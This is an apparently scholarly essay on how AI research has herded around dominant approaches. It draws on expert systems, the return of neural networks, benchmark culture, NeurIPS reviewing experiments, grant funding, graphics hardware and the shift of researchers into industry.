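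Not all researchers believed the promises. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a "deep unease" about inflated expectations. He set out a worst case in which the military and Japanese projects failed, companies lost interest and researchers renamed their work to avoid any connection with AI. So at least some researchers saw during the boom that it might end badly, and could say so openly. They may not have thought the methods were wrong, since a researcher could expect expert systems to be useful and still find the publicity absurd.

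An expert system's rules covered only the situations their writers foresaw. Outside those situations, the systems gave unreliable answers and lacked the common sense to notice that something was wrong. They handled uncertain information poorly. They also couldn't learn, so people had to revise the rules by hand whenever products or procedures changed. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, well below the savings DEC reported, so XCON was probably a good investment. But few companies had such a large and repetitive task, and many that bought the software found they had to hire new experts to maintain it.

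Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as ambitious ideas that not everyone thought practical, and start-ups with ties to universities sold both. Relational databases became standard in business, while the market for expert systems collapsed. Enthusiasm and investment had brought expert systems into companies, but customers gave them up once they saw the cost of upkeep. The specialised workstations that many expert systems ran on also lost out to cheaper general-purpose machines.

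At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its flagship attempt to build a self-driving land vehicle and redirected computing research towards faster numerical machines, partly because of disappointing results and partly because of general budget cuts. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. In *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh reports no sign that established AI professors left for other subjects in large numbers. But grants became scarcer, so there were fewer openings for doctoral students and postdocs. The field could therefore change direction mainly through who entered it, without many senior researchers changing their minds.

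Expert systems survived in part. Companies kept using rule-based programs under the name "business logic", and database software adopted some of the same techniques. A count of papers about "expert systems" would miss this, and it would also be a poor measure of the boom. Senator found only nine papers with "expert" or "expert system" in the title at the 1982 conference, although 23 described applications. In 2025, 264 titles at the same conference mentioned large language models. The conference was much smaller in 1982, but the contrast still suggests that expert systems never dominated AI research as much as they dominated the business press.

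Sources also disagree about how varied symbolic AI was. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes the years before 1987 as a time of many rival theories, whereas Haigh's textbooks cover only symbolic theories. Both can be right, because researchers argued fiercely about how to represent knowledge while mostly agreeing that intelligence consisted of manipulating symbols.

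Agreement on one approach hurt language research. In 1977 the linguist Yorick Wilks observed that nearly all AI language programs relied on giving the computer knowledge. Meanwhile, a group at IBM was developing a system that transcribed speech using statistics about which words tend to follow which. The group had little need for linguists but needed a lot of text. Its best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably recognise a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although processing a sentence took a mainframe all night. By about 1992, statistical methods had entered the mainstream of language processing.

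IBM did not regard this work as AI and funded it because it wanted new uses for its mainframes. Because IBM funded the alternative for its own reasons, the AI field's concentration on symbols did less harm than it might have. The mainframe was also slow, so even a more open-minded AI field would probably have had trouble getting practical results much sooner.

### Neural networks before 2012

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on back-propagation, a method for training networks with several layers, which Widrow had been unable to do. It works backwards from the network's errors to calculate how each weight should change. The method was slow even on small problems. Papert noted that one network needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn XOR, and he thought enthusiasts were exaggerating the method's promise.

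*Neurons spike back*, a 2018 history, says that supporters of symbolic AI long "mocked and ostracized" neural network researchers. Haigh gives a more mixed account. In 1994, the professor in charge of AI at Manchester University named neural networks as the most recent of the field's three or so successes, and two of the group's seven members worked on them. The following year, a leading textbook gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters. The field had responded fairly quickly to the new evidence, although neural networks then stayed marginal until the 2010s.

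Supporters of neural networks found money in several places. Bell Labs paid for work on reading handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 commercial machines were using the technology to read cheques. Hinton moved to Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in missile defence. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a programme, directed by Hinton, that brought together a small group of neural network researchers, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Other groups worked in engineering or psychology departments, where they did not depend on the approval of AI professors.

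Neural network researchers had their own meeting in NeurIPS, so those who expected a poor reception at AI conferences could stay away. A low number of neural network papers at an AI conference might therefore reflect rejections or authors who never submitted, which makes it hard to measure how unfairly reviewers treated these researchers. By 2011, machine learning specialists were reluctant to engage with AI conferences too. The chair of the main European AI conference invited them to help run it and found few who were interested.

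AlexNet settled much of the argument in 2012. In the ImageNet competition, a program could make five guesses about what a photograph showed. AlexNet's guesses were all wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Some of its rivals used specialised methods that researchers had refined for years. Every entrant faced the same test, so anyone could see the difference without accepting a theory about the brain. *CCC at AAAS Panel Recap* (Gill, 2023) reports that the computer scientist Bo Li recalled working on a related but different method in 2011, and that by 2012 all research was about deep networks. "All" must be an exaggeration, since the competition took place late that year, but it suggests how abrupt the change felt.

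Scholars disagree about why the breakthrough came then. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning won because it made unusually good use of large datasets and faster computers, not because of a major intellectual advance. Haigh gives more credit to new kinds of network that Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and others developed while the field had little support. AlexNet needed both, but back-propagation and networks designed for images had existed for over twenty years, while ImageNet's million or so labelled photographs and cheap graphics chips were recent. Data and hardware therefore explain the timing better than the end of a prejudice against neural networks does. But the breakthrough also required people who knew how to build and train such networks, and there were few of them when the chips arrived.

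### The approaches that never came back

Neural networks are a misleading example because they succeeded. In 1996 the philosopher Andy Clark listed three main approaches to AI: symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life. Artificial life aimed to produce lifelike behaviour through simulated evolution and similar methods. It had talented supporters and exciting early results, including programs that reproduced, mutated and competed for computer time. Biologists still simulate living processes, but artificial life faded as a field, and few people now cite its supporters as proof that outsiders are right.

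Cyc is an even closer parallel to neural networks, because its supporters persisted for longer. If it had succeeded, Doug Lenat's persistence might be as famous as Hinton's. Lenat began the project in the 1980s to give computers common sense by writing down everyday knowledge. He estimated that after about 2,000 person-years of work, the system would know enough to learn the rest by reading. A company took it over in 1994 and has expanded it to 30 million rules, but the system never learned to acquire general knowledge by reading.

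Funders hear far more appeals for patience than they can grant. Denicoff told Olazaran that researchers had often assured him they would have succeeded with "just one more million dollars". Rosenblatt could have made the same claim with some justification, but in 1969 nobody could have distinguished it from the many that came to nothing.

The usual story also leaves out people who did well by leaving. After giving up neural networks, Widrow applied the training rule he had developed for them to antennas that could tune out interference. Other engineers used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines and speed up modems. Widrow's collaborator Marcian Hoff went to Intel, where he received credit for inventing the microprocessor. If both had kept working on neural networks, they would have waited about twenty years for back-propagation to become widely known, and telecommunications would have been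 worse off.

A few groups may still have been right to continue, because a minority can be worth having even if it usually turns out to be wrong, as in Kitcher's model. A fair test would compare the total cost of all the small groups in AI around 1990, including those that came to nothing, with what they produced together. One success as large as deep learning could outweigh the failure of nearly all the others.

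## How do publishing and hiring reward work inside the dominant approach?

An AI researcher's career depends largely on getting papers into a few big conferences. Work inside the dominant approach has an advantage there even if no reviewer is biased, because it is quicker to produce and easier to compare with earlier papers. Two experiments at NeurIPS found that a different set of reviewers would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Since acceptance depends partly on luck, researchers who produce papers more quickly also benefit from being able to submit more of them. There is less evidence that reviewers or employers favour the dominant approach for its own sake.

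### What a new method has to beat

A paper that introduces a new method usually has to show that the method beats existing ones on a benchmark. Koch and Peterson trace this expectation to the military research agency DARPA. Until the 1980s, DARPA gave its AI grants mostly to a few trusted laboratories and did little to check their results. Some of its managers couldn't judge the work they paid for. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they watched speakers at project meetings for signs of nervousness.

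In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would run their programs on recordings they had never heard, and whoever transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. Everyone had to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year, with five more teams taking part, the statistical program won easily. Linguists had dismissed such methods as "dumb engineering", but they could not dispute the results.

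Koch and Peterson, who interviewed 45 people for their history, call the older way of judging research "organic". Researchers read a paper, argue about it and gradually adopt or ignore it, weighing its accuracy against its simplicity, its cost and how well anyone can explain the result. Benchmarks replaced much of this with a single number. Other standards survived for a while. Early machine learning papers, for example, often included a graph of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could look impressive. Tables of final scores have largely replaced those graphs.

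The change suited deep learning, which makes excellent use of extra data but is hard to explain. In *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the argument, Koch and Peterson add that deep learning made researchers rely more on benchmarks. It was hard to see how a large network reached its answers, so other researchers had little except the scores to judge it by. They also think benchmarks make researchers cautious, because when a paper needs the best score, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the method that currently has it.

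A new method also has to compete with years of work on established ones. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper for ICML on the limits of benchmarks, points out that established methods come with well-tested settings, training recipes and software, much of which a new method's supporters must rebuild before a comparison is fair. Their example is translation. Researchers had tried neural networks for it by 1997, but statistical methods stayed ahead until the mid-2010s, when better hardware, data and training techniques let neural networks overtake them.

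These arguments show that benchmarks disadvantage methods that need time, but not that they protect the dominant approach. The speech contests overturned the rule-based methods that most AI researchers then preferred, and ImageNet did the same to the specialised vision methods of 2012. In both cases, a shared test forced experts to accept an approach that many of them had disliked. Benchmarks seem to enforce agreement about the goal much more than about the method. Researchers can get a hearing with almost any method if it wins on the current test, but they will struggle if they think the test measures the wrong thing.

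Without shared tests, it would also be harder to tell good methods from bad ones. In the early 1960s, two researchers at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits so that laboratories could compare programs for reading them (Orr and Kang, 2024, *AI as a Sport*). One published program had recognised 78.4% of characters in its inventors' own test, but it recognised only 19.6% of those in the shared collection. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks, including that they give big technology companies an advantage, but still credits benchmarks with driving the field's progress.

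Reviewers sometimes accept a promising idea that has not been shown to outperform existing methods. Lotfi and colleagues recall the 2014 paper "Generative Adversarial Nets", in which one network learns to produce realistic images by trying to fool another. It did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for NeurIPS. The conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

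### The same few datasets

Researchers tend to choose the same benchmarks, though they are free to use others. *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), an AIhub interview with Bernard Koch, describes his study with Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster of about 130 research communities, each working on one task such as recognising faces. The study used a public website that links papers to the datasets they test on. Many communities relied on a few datasets, and this concentration had grown since 2015. Of roughly 400 institutions that had created datasets, datasets from about 12 accounted for at least half of all use.

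Cost is part of the reason, since a good dataset can take millions of dollars to build. But communities also left many of their own datasets unused and borrowed from other tasks. Orr and Kang report that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from elsewhere. Koch argues that a paper needs a widely recognised dataset to be taken seriously, even if its authors know of a more suitable one. That would be herding in the strict sense, because the authors would be following the crowd against their own judgement. However, this is Koch's interpretation, and the counts alone can't confirm it. A common dataset is also useful because it lets readers compare a new result with hundreds of old ones.

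Koch says the study did not test whether the concentration does harm. If it does, it probably narrows the questions people ask more than the methods they use. When an American company builds a popular dataset, it chooses a problem it cares about, and researchers elsewhere then spend years on that problem.

### Who reviews the paper

NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and relied on more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). When most of the available reviewers work on deep learning, a deep learning paper will probably get several who know its subject well, while a paper on programs that learn symbolic rules might get one or none.

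It isn't obvious that this would hurt her. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) analysed nine years of public ICLR reviews and found that, in the years that recorded reviewers' confidence, more confident reviewers gave slightly lower scores. This may be because experts notice more faults, or because people hesitate to condemn what they don't understand. Reviewers don't always dislike novelty either. Bao and colleagues cite research on 49 journals in which peer review favoured novel papers, although conferences may differ.

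Huang compared ICLR papers with the same average score and found that the conference was less likely to accept those whose reviewers disagreed more. This ought to harm unusual work, which some reviewers may love and others dismiss, but the effect is tiny. Raising the standard deviation of a paper's scores by one point reduced its chance of acceptance about as much as lowering its average by 0.04 points.

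Deadlines may matter more. Authors at NeurIPS in 2021 had a week to answer their reviews, which is enough time to run one more comparison with existing code but not to build a new tool. Rejected authors then resubmit elsewhere quickly. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) found that 427 of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 were published elsewhere, and the two most common destinations were conferences with deadlines six days and one month after the decisions. This timetable suits papers that need only light revision, because authors who spend six months on an experiment that reviewers requested will miss several deadlines.

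### Two committees for one paper

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the NeurIPS programme chairs in 2014, tested their own reviewers. They divided them into two committees and had both independently judge the same randomly chosen tenth, approximately, of the submissions. In 2021 that year's chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They copied each selected paper, split its reviewers at random between the two copies and didn't tell them that a copy existed.

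| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Papers not accepted that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

The committees did only slightly better than chance. They mostly agreed about which papers to leave out but often disagreed about which were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, with only three in common. A stricter conference would therefore be more arbitrary. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because many papers are close to the borderline. When the chairs asked senior committee members about the split decisions, they answered 48% of the time that the paper could have gone either way.

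Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a review score is personal opinion. They modelled the score a reviewer gives a paper as a sum, y = f + b + e, where f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is the reviewer's general generosity, and e is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. They estimated the variances of f, b and e at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After the chairs corrected for generosity, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

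Reviewers in 2014 also marked papers that were unusually original or likely to be influential. The two committees agreed less on these marks (a correlation of 0.27) than on overall quality (0.55). Some of the gap must be due to the format, since reviewers gave only a yes or no for these marks but scored quality out of ten. Even so, the gap suggests that it is riskier for an author to rely on originality than on overall quality.

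Cortes and Lawrence also found no significant correlation between accepted papers' quality scores and their citations seven years later. The correlation was weak among rejected papers, and the most cited of them had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Citations are a poor test of quality when a field may be herding, because papers on fashionable topics attract more of them. But if reviewers had simply favored fashionable papers, their scores should have predicted citations fairly well.

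The NeurIPS figures show no sign that review has become more random as the conferences have grown, though many researchers believe it has. For ICLR, Huang used the real scores to simulate two committees for each paper and estimated that they would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend from 2017 to 2025. The simulation probably makes reviewers look too consistent, because its four-reviewer committees disagreed less often than the real ones at NeurIPS.

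### Counting papers

Inconsistent reviews reward people who submit a lot. Suppose the student can write either one strong paper on her symbolic project, which a NeurIPS committee would accept, or four weaker papers on agents, which a committee would reject. If reviewers were perfectly consistent, only the symbolic paper would get in. With odds like those of 2021, the symbolic paper has a 49% chance of acceptance and each agent paper has a 15% chance. She can then expect an average of 0.49 acceptances from the symbolic paper and 0.6 from the four agent papers.

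She would find it hard to write four quick papers on symbolic learning instead, because quick papers need existing code, benchmarks and results to compare against, and those exist mainly for popular approaches. Rewarding volume therefore favors popular topics, even if reviewers have nothing against unpopular ones.

Randomness also has an advantage for unpopular work. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if committees are going to make mistakes, they should make different ones, because otherwise they might reject the same kind of paper every time. If the student's strong paper had the same 49% chance at each of three conferences, it would have an 87% chance of getting into at least one. An established researcher can wait for that, but a student about to apply for jobs may not be able to.

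How much the luck matters depends on how employers use the results. Cortes and Lawrence worry that as the field grows and people know less about each other's work, the number of papers at top conferences is becoming a substitute for judging the researcher. They say companies have begun to use this count in performance reviews too. Both are experienced insiders describing what they have observed, but they did not measure how many jobs depend on paper counts. They are surely right that the counts are least reliable for people early in their careers. If doctoral programmes also count papers, they will be judging applicants who have had time for only one or two submissions.

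Employers don't seem to want complete conformity. Bao and colleagues cite research suggesting that postdocs who shift their focus slightly can do better when applying for university posts. They also cite work finding that changing topics often reduced researchers' output early in their careers but increased it later. The student may therefore be wise to start on agents and return to symbolic learning once she has a secure job, if she still wants to.

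### Who changed direction after 2012

Bao, Lu and Li's study of machine learning careers gives the best evidence of what researchers do when the dominant approach changes. They followed 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, tracking their papers at those conferences until 2022. For each year, they measured each researcher's persistence, meaning how closely that year's papers resembled their earlier ones.

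To do this, they used software that represents each title and abstract as a list of numbers, placing papers with related content close together. They compared equal numbers of new and old papers, repeated the comparison 1,000 times with different samples, and expressed the average similarity on a scale from 0 to 100. The typical score was only 41. This measure suits a study of paradigms because it would count somebody as having moved if they switched to deep learning while studying the same problem.

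They then estimated, in simplified form:

outcome = β₁ × persistence + β₂ × persistence × (1 after 2012, otherwise 0) + past record + collaborators + researcher effect + year effect

The outcome is either the number of papers or their impact, measured as the percentage of papers from the same conference and year with fewer citations. The researcher effect removes fixed differences in ability or ambition, so the model effectively compares each person's more persistent years with their less persistent ones. The year effect removes changes that affected everyone.

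After 2012, an extra ten points of persistence was associated with a loss of 1.8 percentile points of impact and a gain of about 0.28 papers a year. The impact penalty was close to zero until 2015, so people who ignored deep learning lost little at first. By 2022, the penalty had grown to around 2.8 percentile points for every ten points of persistence.

Prolific researchers were the slowest to change direction. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence, while previous citations made almost no difference. Researchers with long-standing collaborators also changed less. This fits a system that rewards paper counts, because the most productive researchers had the most output to lose while retraining.

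With every control included, the model explains only about 3% of the variation in papers' impact, and persistence alone explains 0.4%. The effect could still be real, because citations depend on many things that no model of careers includes. But a researcher in 2013 could not have predicted much about a paper's reception from how far it departed from earlier work. Using a different method, Bao and colleagues compared 926 pairs of similar researchers and found that the more persistent of each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was one point lower, but that gap could easily have been chance.

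Topic popularity explains only part of the citation penalty for persistence. Persistent researchers still had fewer citations than others who wrote on the same topic in the same year, though the gap was about a fifth smaller. The remaining gap might reflect reviewers' tastes or better work by those who moved, and the study can't separate the two. It also can't show that moving would have helped those who stayed, because the people who moved furthest may have been the ones whose skills transferred most easily.

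The study most clearly shows inertia rather than herding into deep learning, since the productive researchers were the ones who held back from it. When Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their impact, the total still rose with persistence, so researchers who wanted both output and impact had good reason to stay where they were. This probably slowed the move into deep learning after 2012. The same reward now gives deep learning researchers a reason to stay, whatever they think of the field's prospects. Such a field will look like a herd between revolutions, although many researchers are in it because of what they learned to do years ago.

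### More papers than ever

The pressure to publish has grown along with the number of people publishing. NeurIPS had 1,678 submissions in 2014 and more than twelve times as many in 2025. ICLR received roughly 7,000 in 2024, 12,000 in 2025 and nearly 20,000 in 2026, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), which attributes the increase partly to language models making papers easier to write.

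There is good evidence that language models increase researchers' output. Kusumegi et al. (2026) studied 2.1 million preprints from several sciences and found that researchers who began writing with language models produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Many of the new papers combined sophisticated language with weak content. Yet these researchers also cited a wider range of earlier work, including newer and less popular papers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if language models simply pushed everyone toward the same popular work.

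Authors also have little reason to hold back papers, because submitting one costs them almost nothing and other people do the reviewing. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (Mu, 2025) notes that, in a simple model, a journal can set a fee that deters authors with weak papers but not those with good ones, who expect to be accepted. The fee works less neatly once authors can choose how much effort to put in, because it changes how much everyone chooses. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) proposes instead that authors volunteer for a lottery that rejects some papers before review, so that reviewers can do a better job on the rest. This assumes that reviewers make worse decisions when they have more papers. The NeurIPS and ICLR figures don't support that so far, perhaps because the conferences have recruited more reviewers as they grew.

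Reducing the work of writing papers could also change how thorough they are. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, model a researcher who spends time s finding out how valuable a project is, then either drops it or develops it. Publishing takes some unavoidable work, a, such as making figures and formatting. She can then spend extra time, b, improving the paper, with diminishing returns. She stops when another hour would be worth more on the next project.

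For example, suppose that all projects are equally valuable, that s and a together take four months, and that each month of extra work closes 63% of the remaining gap between the paper and its full potential. To get the most value per month, she should spend 1.9 months on extra work, which brings the paper to 86% of its potential. If language models cut the four months to two, she should spend only 1.5 months on extra work, which brings the paper to 78%. She would then finish a project every 3.5 months instead of every 5.9. Duede and colleagues call this doing "more, less well".

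Faster work doesn't always have this effect in their model. If language models mainly speed up the extra work, such as further experiments and checks, papers become more thorough. Researchers become pickier about what they publish if the models mainly speed up the search for good projects, and less picky if they mainly speed up the writing. In the example above, the total value she produces per month rises by about half, so less thorough papers need not mean worse science. The conclusion would be gloomier if her rewards depended on the number of papers rather than their value.

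The model treats all topics alike, so it can't be used to predict herding. The effect on herding depends largely on which parts of research language models speed up most. If they only make writing faster, areas with ready-made code and benchmarks will gain a larger advantage, because writing is a larger share of the work there. But language models can also write code, and the student avoided the symbolic project mainly because she would have to build her own tools. If an AI system could build them in a week, she might get her several papers from the project she believes in.

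## How do money, computing power and company jobs steer AI research?

Companies now employ most AI researchers and build nearly all of the leading models. Their money has strengthened deep learning's position, but most of it arrived after deep learning had started to outperform other approaches. It therefore explains why so many researchers now work on deep learning better than it explains why they first turned to it. The computer chips available around 2012 had more to do with that initial shift. Grant panels probably hold back some unusual research too, although most of the evidence for this comes from medicine.

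### Grants for unusual research

The experiment on novel proposals mentioned earlier (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*) took place at an American medical school. Each of 142 reviewers scored 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, on a ten-point scale. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's names. Novelty clearly lowered scores only for the most novel fifth of proposals, and among the least novel ones a little more novelty raised the score. In an earlier version of the study, summarised by the Innovation Growth Lab, one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150.

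The experiment could not settle whether very novel proposals deserved their lower scores, because nobody can assign novelty at random, but Boudreau and colleagues controlled for applicants' publication records and proposal topics. They also found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, so sharply divided reviews were apparently not the main problem.

The experiment gives firmer evidence that reviewers score proposals lower when the work is close to their own field. The closest reviewers gave scores roughly one point below those of the most distant. If panels reviewing AI research behave the same way, unpopular approaches would have some protection, because fewer specialists are available to notice their faults.

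Discussion among reviewers can make panels more cautious. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran two grant competitions with 369 reviewers and showed them scores from other reviewers. Reviewers lowered their own scores after seeing lower ones by more than they raised them after seeing higher ones. A proposal that divides a panel will therefore tend to score worse once reviewers see each other's scores.

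Large funders may penalise risk more than novelty. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 grant cycles at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth. The NIH renewed risky grants less often than others, but it renewed grants for novel research more often.

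| Sign of risk | Difference in renewal rate |
|---|---|
| The papers disrupted earlier work instead of consolidating it | −11.1 points |
| The results were extreme, either breakthroughs or failures | −9.5 points |
| The researcher had moved away from their own earlier work | −6.9 points |
| The research differed from what others in the field were doing | −4.0 points |

The penalty in the bottom row is the smallest, and it comes closest to a penalty for avoiding crowded topics. Because Azoulay and Greenblatt judged risk by how projects turned out, some of the penalty may reflect failures that did not deserve more money. But among the grants the NIH renewed, patents cited papers from the risky ones more often, which suggests that panels set too high a bar for risky projects.

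The European Research Council, by contrast, was less likely to fund applicants with a history of highly novel work, even if they also had excellent publications, although the European Commission set it up to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research?* found that this penalty was greatest for people early in their careers and those outside top institutions. Journals seem to behave differently. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found that the 49 journals mentioned earlier favoured novel manuscripts even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic about less novel ones. This is probably because editors can see whether a finished project worked, whereas grant panels have to guess whether a proposed one will.

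None of these studies is specifically about AI. The closest evidence comes from research on grant proposals to the NIH and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science. Reviewers seemed to favour abstracts that applicants had written with help from language models. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), one of the researchers suggests that reviewers may prefer incremental, practical projects that lead to several publications. The student's agents project fits that description much better than her symbolic one, but the suggestion is only a possible explanation for why reviewers seemed to favour the abstracts written with AI help.

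Public funders have sometimes made AI research more varied. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, point out that US federal money supported alternative approaches long before anyone knew which would succeed. They are computing researchers arguing for more such funding, but the history supports them. DARPA, for example, paid for the speech recognition contests that statistical methods won. A programme manager with a budget can fund an idea that a review panel would rate poorly, though DARPA's managers also funded symbolic AI for years.

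### Why graphics chips favoured neural networks

Before 2012, most machine learning researchers considered deep networks impractical to run and, according to Bao and colleagues, theoretically inelegant. Graphics chips made them practical, because neural networks mostly use the kind of arithmetic these chips do best.

Suppose one layer of a network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the layer has a million weights. Let W be the table of weights, and let X hold the inputs for 100 photographs, one per column. The outputs before any threshold are the matrix product Y = WX, with entries yᵢⱼ = Σₖ wᵢₖxₖⱼ.

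This takes 100 million multiplications, but they belong to 100,000 separate sums, and no sum depends on the result of another. A chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units can therefore work on thousands of sums at once. Video games need the same ability because the computer has to calculate the colours of a huge number of pixels for every frame.

Matrix multiplication also requires few memory fetches per multiplication, which helps because fetching a number often takes longer than multiplying it. The layer needs only 1.1 million different numbers (the weights and the inputs) for its 100 million multiplications, so the chip can do about 90 multiplications for each number it fetches. Training requires two more matrix products of the same size, one to carry the errors backwards through the layer and one to calculate how each weight should change. Nearly all the work of training is therefore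 matrix multiplication.

The student's symbolic program would try a rule and use the result to choose the next one, so many of its steps would have to wait for earlier ones. Graphics chips also run their arithmetic units in groups that carry out the same instruction together. When the units in a group need different instructions, the chip has to run those instructions one after another.

New hardware can change which of two methods is faster. If a fraction s of a program's work has to happen in sequence, and a chip speeds up the rest by a factor of P, the program takes s + (1 − s)/P of its original time. Suppose that on an ordinary processor a neural network needs 100 hours to solve a problem and a symbolic program needs 10. A graphics chip then speeds up parallel work a hundredfold. If 0.1% of the network's work is sequential, it now takes 1.1 hours. If half of the symbolic program's work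 is sequential, it still takes about 5 hours. The network is now more than four times faster than the symbolic program, although neither method has improved.

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. The history of neural networks fits her argument well. In the early 2010s, Google's researchers trained large networks on about 16,000 ordinary processors, which few universities could have afforded. In 2013 a group led by Adam Coates at Stanford trained networks with a billion weights on three machines with graphics chips.

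The word "lottery" slightly exaggerates the role of luck. By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer make processors much faster at doing one thing at a time, so they were adding units that worked in parallel. Methods that involve many independent calculations would have benefited from almost any chip that came next. Luck mainly affected the timing, because video game players paid for the chips' development.

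Luck has mattered less since then, because companies now design chips for neural networks. An approach that needs different hardware starts at a large disadvantage. Jensen and colleagues cite neuromorphic computing, which uses circuits that imitate neurons more directly and need much less power. Its results can vary between machines, and it lacks standard methods and benchmarks because few people work on it. They think the field may also put off early-career researchers, who would have to learn neuroscience, physics and electrical engineering as well as computer science.

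The poor results of neuromorphic computing are weak evidence against the idea because, like some other approaches, it has had little investment. Comparing methods by the arithmetic or energy they need, as well as by their scores, would reduce the advantage of methods that suit today's chips, but it would not make up for the years of work that the others have not received.

### The growth of company research

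In 2021 the US government's non-defence agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, the same amount that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, though much of this must have gone on products rather than research. In drug research, by contrast, companies have paid for about half the work in recent decades, and public or non-profit funders for the other half.

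*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census records to follow the careers of 42,000 AI researchers. The first three rows below are from that paper. The other figures come from Stanford University's annual AI Index, as the newsletter *The Antibiotic Warning* reports them.

| | Companies' share, earlier | Companies' share, later |
|---|---|---|
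| AI researchers in the US | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |
| AI papers | 27% (2000) | 32% (2019) |
| AI patents | 86% (2000) | 95% (2019) |
| New American AI doctorates taking company jobs | 41% (2011) | 71% (2022) |
| Notable AI models | 60% (2023) | over 90% (2025) |

Companies employ two-thirds of the researchers but produce only a third of the papers, so publication counts overstate the importance of universities. The figures for models may also exaggerate the companies' lead in ideas, because building a famous model requires a large budget as well as a good idea.

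Few universities can afford to train the largest models. *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) reports that GPT-3 took around a month to train in 2020 and cost tens of millions of dollars. In image recognition, company models were on average 29 times bigger than university models by 2021. On Canada's national research computing network, demand for graphics chips grew 25-fold in under a decade, and in the early 2020s the network could meet only about a fifth of it. Färber and Tampakis cite earlier researchers who argued that elite universities gained access to computing power by working with companies, while less prestigious ones lost ground.

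Limited computing power could push academics toward the dominant approach or away from it. Academics who can't train large models can still study or adapt models that companies have released, which keeps them within the dominant approach. They also have a reason to look for methods that need less computing power, because they can't compete by scaling. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) cites 2024 research which found that academics were more likely than company researchers to produce novel AI work. Giving universities more chips would let them check companies' results, but it might also encourage them to do more of the research that companies already do.

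### Who moves to a company

The best-paid company researchers earn far more than any university is likely to pay. Akcigit and colleagues found that, after adjusting for inflation, company researchers' earnings at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while the same figure for academics rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Academics who moved to a company eventually earned 63% more than similar people who moved to another university.

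The timing suggests that technical success attracted the money. Top company pay began rising sharply around the time of AlexNet in 2012. Moves by researchers under 40 to large, long-established companies increased after Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, but moves to other companies did not. By the early 2020s, about 3.4% of AI academics were leaving for industry each year, up from 2.2% around 2010. Researchers who followed the money were therefore often also following good evidence of technical success, and pay records can't show whether the money or the evidence mattered more to them.

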